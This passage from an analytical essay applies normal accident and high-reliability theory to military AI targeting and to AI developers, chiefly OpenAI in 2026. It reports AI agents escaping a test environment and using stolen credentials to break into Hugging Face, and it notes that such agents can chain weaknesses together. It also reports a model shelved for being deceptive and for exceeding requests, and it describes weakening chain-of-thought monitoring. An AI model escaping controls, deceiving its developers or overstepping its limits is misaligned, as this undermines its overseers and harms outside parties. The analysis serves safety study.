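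Wars since 2020 have provided few good tests of the prediction. Scharre worried most about weapons that could do great damage before anyone stopped them. The drones common in Ukraine often share software, but a typical one carries a single warhead and flies only a short distance after an operator has chosen its target. A shared flaw would probably lead to the loss of many drones before it killed many friendly soldiers.

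Such a flaw could also escape notice. An exploding drone destroys much of the evidence, and from a distance a software fault looks much like jamming. An army that found a common fault would have a strong reason to keep it secret, because an enemy could exploit it.

The Minab strike suggests a form of common failure that Scharre does not emphasize in his model. Weapons of different types can all hit the wrong places if they take their targets from one outdated database. The UN mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports center in Lamerd, though there is no public evidence that the two strikes had the same cause. An audit of how many other Iranian targets had outdated records would show whether Minab was an isolated error or whether there were similar errors that journalists had not found.

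### Human approval as a safeguard

People approved the attack on the F/A-18 in 2024 and the shot at the Tornado in 2003, and they probably approved the attack on the school in Minab too. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision there, though he was not reporting a finding of the inquiry. But according to Albergotti, Palantir and the military have shown no wish to take people out of such decisions. The prediction that human approval can fail therefore has good support, and armed forces use human approval so widely that we should expect failures.

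It is much less certain that AI makes approval fail more often. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, warns that commanders may defer too readily to a computer's recommendations. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Maven project, told Albergotti that the military risked "short-circuiting critical human review." Yet the errors in Afghanistan show that people also approve bad targets for other reasons. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know how many proposed targets reviewers rejected with and without it, and how many of the approved ones later proved wrong. The rejected targets are secret, and because they were not struck, journalists have no wreckage to examine.

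Even the military may not know the second number. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," regardless of who made the decision. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

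The failures also need different remedies. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide, so more time might have saved the Tornado. A reviewer of the Minab target with another hour but the same database would probably have approved it again. That reviewer needed independent information, such as a recent image or the analyst's note, and an order to look for it.

### Escalation at machine speed

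The known events of the Iran war do not amount to a flash war. The war began with an order from President Trump, Maven helped the United States carry out a deliberate attack more quickly, and the two sides were still fighting nine months later. Iran's ambassador to the UN did tell the Security Council in November that rapid technological change increases the risk of escalation and miscalculation.

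In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. This is some evidence for the view that such accidents need not lead governments to war, though it involved one unarmed missile, no AI and no automated response. If Pakistan's defenses had been set to respond to a launch automatically, its leaders' restraint might not have mattered.

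Both sides in Ukraine have had automated weapons, but the war is a poor test of accidental escalation because the governments were already fighting at full scale. Altmann and Sauer's scenario requires rival swarms that are close together in a crisis and can fire without approval. No government has publicly acknowledged deploying its forces that way, so the lack of a known flash war is weak evidence about how such swarms would behave.

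A short exchange might also stay secret, particularly in cyberspace, where Scharre thought a flash war more plausible. Two programs could attack each other for seconds and leave only an unexplained outage. Governments would also have reason to hide a near miss between physical weapons, because admitting one could embarrass commanders and reveal how the weapons work. Outsiders learned of many close calls from 1962 only when Sagan published them three decades later.

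## Studies of AI developers as organizations

Sagan could judge how well the American nuclear forces learned from their close calls because records and witnesses eventually became available. If his findings also hold for AI developers, conflicting goals will weaken their safety measures, and they will learn too little from small failures. Some hope instead that developers, and the organizations that use their systems, can become high-reliability organizations. Most of the literature draws on other industries, because AI companies reveal little about how they make decisions. The most detailed recent evidence comes from events at OpenAI in the second half of 2026.

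### Dietterich on high reliability

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, made an early version of the hopeful case. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, started from the fact that a human organization deploys every AI system. What has to be reliable is therefore the combination of people and software. Dietterich took five traits of high-reliability organizations from a 1999 review by Karl Weick and two colleagues, and asked for something similar in AI systems:

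| Trait | What reliable organizations do | What Dietterich asks of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every error and near miss, and treat a lack of failures as a sign of poor vigilance | Watch their own behavior, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies |
| Reluctance to simplify | Seek several explanations of an event from people with different expertise | Combine diverse models, so that one model's error matters less |
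| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group constantly aware of what the system is doing | Behave in ways that the team can understand and predict |
| Commitment to resilience | Practice improvising when something surprising happens | Make new plans with people instead of following a fixed policy |
| Under-specified structures | Let anyone raise an alarm and stop work, and spread news of anomalies widely | Know the limits of their own and the operators' expertise, and send problems to the right person |

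Dietterich also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events. It found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alarms were wrong. Most alarms can be wrong even when the software is right about almost every face, because few people in a crowd are wanted. If a crowd of 50,000 includes 20 wanted people, and the software flags all 20 plus 0.4% of everyone else, about 200 of its 220 alarms, or 91%, will be false.

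An organization could manage this by having someone check each alarm. Dietterich did not know the details of the Welsh procedures but thought they could work. An American officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm from a body camera, and Dietterich found it hard to imagine any organizational design that would solve this problem. His advice is useful because it applies to a particular use of AI rather than to all AI. In Perrow's terms, Dietterich wants people to use error-prone software only where there is enough slack to catch its errors.

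The final recommendation is more doubtful. Dietterich wanted AI systems to monitor their human colleagues for complacency, overconfidence and even hubris, and to have the power to halt operations. Hubris is much harder to measure than a valve's position. Such a monitor could make mistakes too, and a mistaken halt can be dangerous during surgery.

Dietterich's note proposes a research program but does not test it. Its main military example comes from Scharre, who reported that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. In 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American fighter, and investigators faulted its crew's training and teamwork. The accident suggests that a reliable organization can lose the habits that made it reliable, though one such accident in decades does not refute high-reliability theory.

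### Hendrycks and colleagues on organizational risk

Dietterich wrote mostly about organizations that use AI. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, applied the same ideas to developers in a chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argued that a developer could cause a disaster by accident even without rivals or malicious users.

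One of their examples comes from OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to write text that people would like. Someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying the code. The model learned to produce the text that people liked least, much of it sexually explicit, and training ran overnight before anyone stopped it. This was a component failure with no serious consequences. It shows that a small error can reverse a system's objective, but not that errors at AI companies tend to combine.

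Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that developers build a safety culture with the five traits Dietterich had listed. They also wanted outside experts to try to make models misbehave, internal auditors to check the company's risk management, and developers to show that a system is safe before going further, rather than wait for someone to show it is dangerous. They warned about "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary work or publicity as a contribution to safety.

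They compared these defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an error causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. The comparison works best if the holes are independent. If a company has five independent safeguards and each misses one dangerous flaw in ten, all five will miss one in 100,000. But if deadline pressure causes all five to miss the same one flaw in 100, the chance that a flaw gets through rises about a thousandfold, to slightly above 1%. The conflicting goals Sagan described can therefore cause a common-mode failure of the organization, and adding a sixth safeguard under the same managers may not help much.

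OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly describes the company's safeguards as "defense in depth". It lists isolated environments for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using a model, and further protections after release. To judge how much protection these layers give, an outsider would need to know whether the same people can relax several of them when a release is late.

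### Normalization of deviance

Staff may not notice safeguards weakening, because each small departure from the rules seems harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in her study of the Challenger disaster. For years engineers had recorded damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, and eventually the engineers who opposed a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

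Challenger broke up on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 safe flights before it were weak evidence of safety because, by the formula used earlier for accident-free records, they are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight.

In September 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applied Vaughan's idea to the leading AI companies. It compares three disasters (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes) and identifies four mechanisms in them. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. The division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. And independent oversight erodes, as it did when Boeing employees carried out much of the safety certification that American regulators were supposed to oversee.

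The paper then cites examples of the same mechanisms in AI: competition among a few companies, the use of benchmark scores as evidence of safety, and the resignations of safety researchers who said their employers put products first. It also compares Boeing's certification of its own aircraft with AI companies' safety policies, which the companies write, apply and enforce themselves. This is the most convincing comparison because outsiders can check it without a company's internal records.

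The method cannot show how often drift leads to disaster, because all three historical cases ended in one. The paper states this limitation and also says it has no "smoking gun" from inside an AI company. Resignations and revised policies are consistent with drift, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. AI developers also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters, though the paper argues that awareness will not help if the organization stays the same.

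Its most useful contribution is a proposed test in which researchers would collect every version of the companies' safety policies and classify each change as stricter or more permissive. Changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, while rules should loosen after competitors act if companies are drifting. Nobody has published the results of such a test, and they would be hard to interpret when a rival's release and a safety incident happen in the same month. The test would also miss cases where managers apply an unchanged policy less strictly, which is how deviance becomes normal in Vaughan's account.

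### The Hugging Face break-in and a canceled release

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

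The agents got out by exploiting several weaknesses in sequence. This resembles a normal accident, but the failures at Three Mile Island coincided by chance, whereas an agent trying to finish a task can search for a combination that works. Risk estimates based on how rarely weaknesses coincide by chance would therefore be too low.

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By then OpenAI had started to change its procedures. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, announced more secure research environments and wider monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement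 learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. The American military left its procedures unchanged after the close calls of 1962, but OpenAI's response is evidence against the idea that organizations never learn from such events. However, OpenAI was responding to a public failure that had harmed another company, so its response does not settle Sagan's harder question of whether organizations learn from failures they could hide.

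One of the new safeguards, reading a model's chain of thought, may also be getting weaker. Three former OpenAI researchers wrote in October that the chain of thought had become less useful for monitoring in the company's newest models, the Astra class. If it reveals less about what a model will do, reading more of it may not make up for the loss.

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive, and that it also went beyond what people had asked it to do without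 checking back with them.

This is the best public evidence of a working check at an AI developer. Test results prevented a release despite production pressure, whereas *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* had raised the concern that such findings lack the authority to change a decision.

So far the evidence is one decision, made while the company was under scrutiny for the break-in. OpenAI confirmed it after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and outsiders might not have learned of a model that went ahead despite poor results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but objected to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A check that depends on the current managers' judgment can disappear when the managers or the finances change.

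Seven weeks later OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models that followed. The delay therefore lasted only weeks, which makes the decision less of a sacrifice but also suggests that stopping an unsafe release can set companies back less than they fear.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three days after the cancellation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

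OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or connect them to METR or the break-in.

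The researchers dispute OpenAI's account of why it fired them. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. It also says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that senior people at OpenAI knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its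 short-term interests.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute on the published evidence, because OpenAI has not described the violations in enough detail to check and the letter is the researchers' own defense. Both sides could be partly right. The letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies during the investigation, so the three researchers may have broken a rule that was new or unclear. A company whose model might be capable of serious cyberattacks also has good reasons to control who receives technical information.

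In normal accident theory, the effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff matters as much as who was right. In Sagan's cases, fear of blame kept people quiet about incidents. If employees cannot tell what their former colleagues did wrong, careful ones may stop talking to evaluators even if the dismissals were justified. According to the letter, this had already begun, which is plausible but rests on the impressions of three people who had just lost their jobs. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, so open disagreement had been common before.

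Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would help whichever account is true, because employees would know what is allowed and the company could enforce the rules without seeming to punish dissent.

### Duties to report incidents

Developers are no longer entirely free to decide which failures to disclose. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said it was aligning with the requirements in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

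The California law, as enacted in 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

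These duties mostly begin after serious harm, so they seldom cover near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under the California definition, though it looks more like the cybersecurity breaches in the European code. In 2018, Maas called for developers to share incidents and warned that an AI near miss may be hard to recognize. A legal threshold based on injury avoids this difficulty because it excludes most near misses.

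*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* proposes two institutions from aviation to fill the gap. One is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and controllers report errors and hazards. NASA, which does not regulate aviation, runs the system and removes names before sharing the reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. These protections encourage people to admit mistakes that caused no harm. The other is the National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings. Because it is independent of the regulator and the industry, it can look for causes that a company would prefer to leave out.

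Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports of AI incidents. The United States has a similar system for medicines. Drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Each report may be a coincidence, so regulators look for patterns across many. This approach would suit common failures of widely used products. It would be less useful for a normal accident, which may happen only once in a particular form and needs a thorough investigation more than a large database.

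Organizations do not automatically learn from incident reports. Before Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator received so many reports that it missed the important one. Carl Macrae, who later studied the Tempe crash, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that healthcare had copied aviation's reporting systems but concentrated on collecting reports instead of investigating them. Companies can also leave important facts out of their reports. In 2023, American regulators already required crash reports for driverless cars, but Cruise's first reports did not mention that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report. The regulator learned the full story because there was a video, and there might not be one of an internal failure at an AI company.

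It is too early to know whether the new AI rules work better. California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also means outsiders will struggle to check whether a company changed anything after a report.

### What outsiders can see of a safety culture

Outsiders can read an AI company's policies and safety reports, follow its releases and listen to former employees, but they usually cannot see how many warnings managers rejected, how often the company shortened a test to meet a deadline, or which near misses staff never reported. The visible signs are also ambiguous, since a rise in reported incidents may only mean that employees have become more willing to report them.

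Placing independent evaluators inside the company could reveal more. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. After the dismissals, the three researchers feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or narrow the access of outside auditors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organizations in a pilot program, so OpenAI had not ended its work with METR.

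The second is still in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but wrote that the assessors did not get employee-level access.

The assessors will examine important but limited parts of the company's work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and reward hacking. The review could show whether the kind of test that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra is good. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls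 on themselves or their successors. These projects mainly evaluate models and tests. Learning whether managers listen to bad news would require different evidence, such as records of past objections and confidential interviews with employees.

The assessors also depend on OpenAI for access, much as the aviation regulator came to depend on Boeing for expertise. Apollo negotiated one protection, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something important, Apollo can at least tell the public that its assessment is incomplete.
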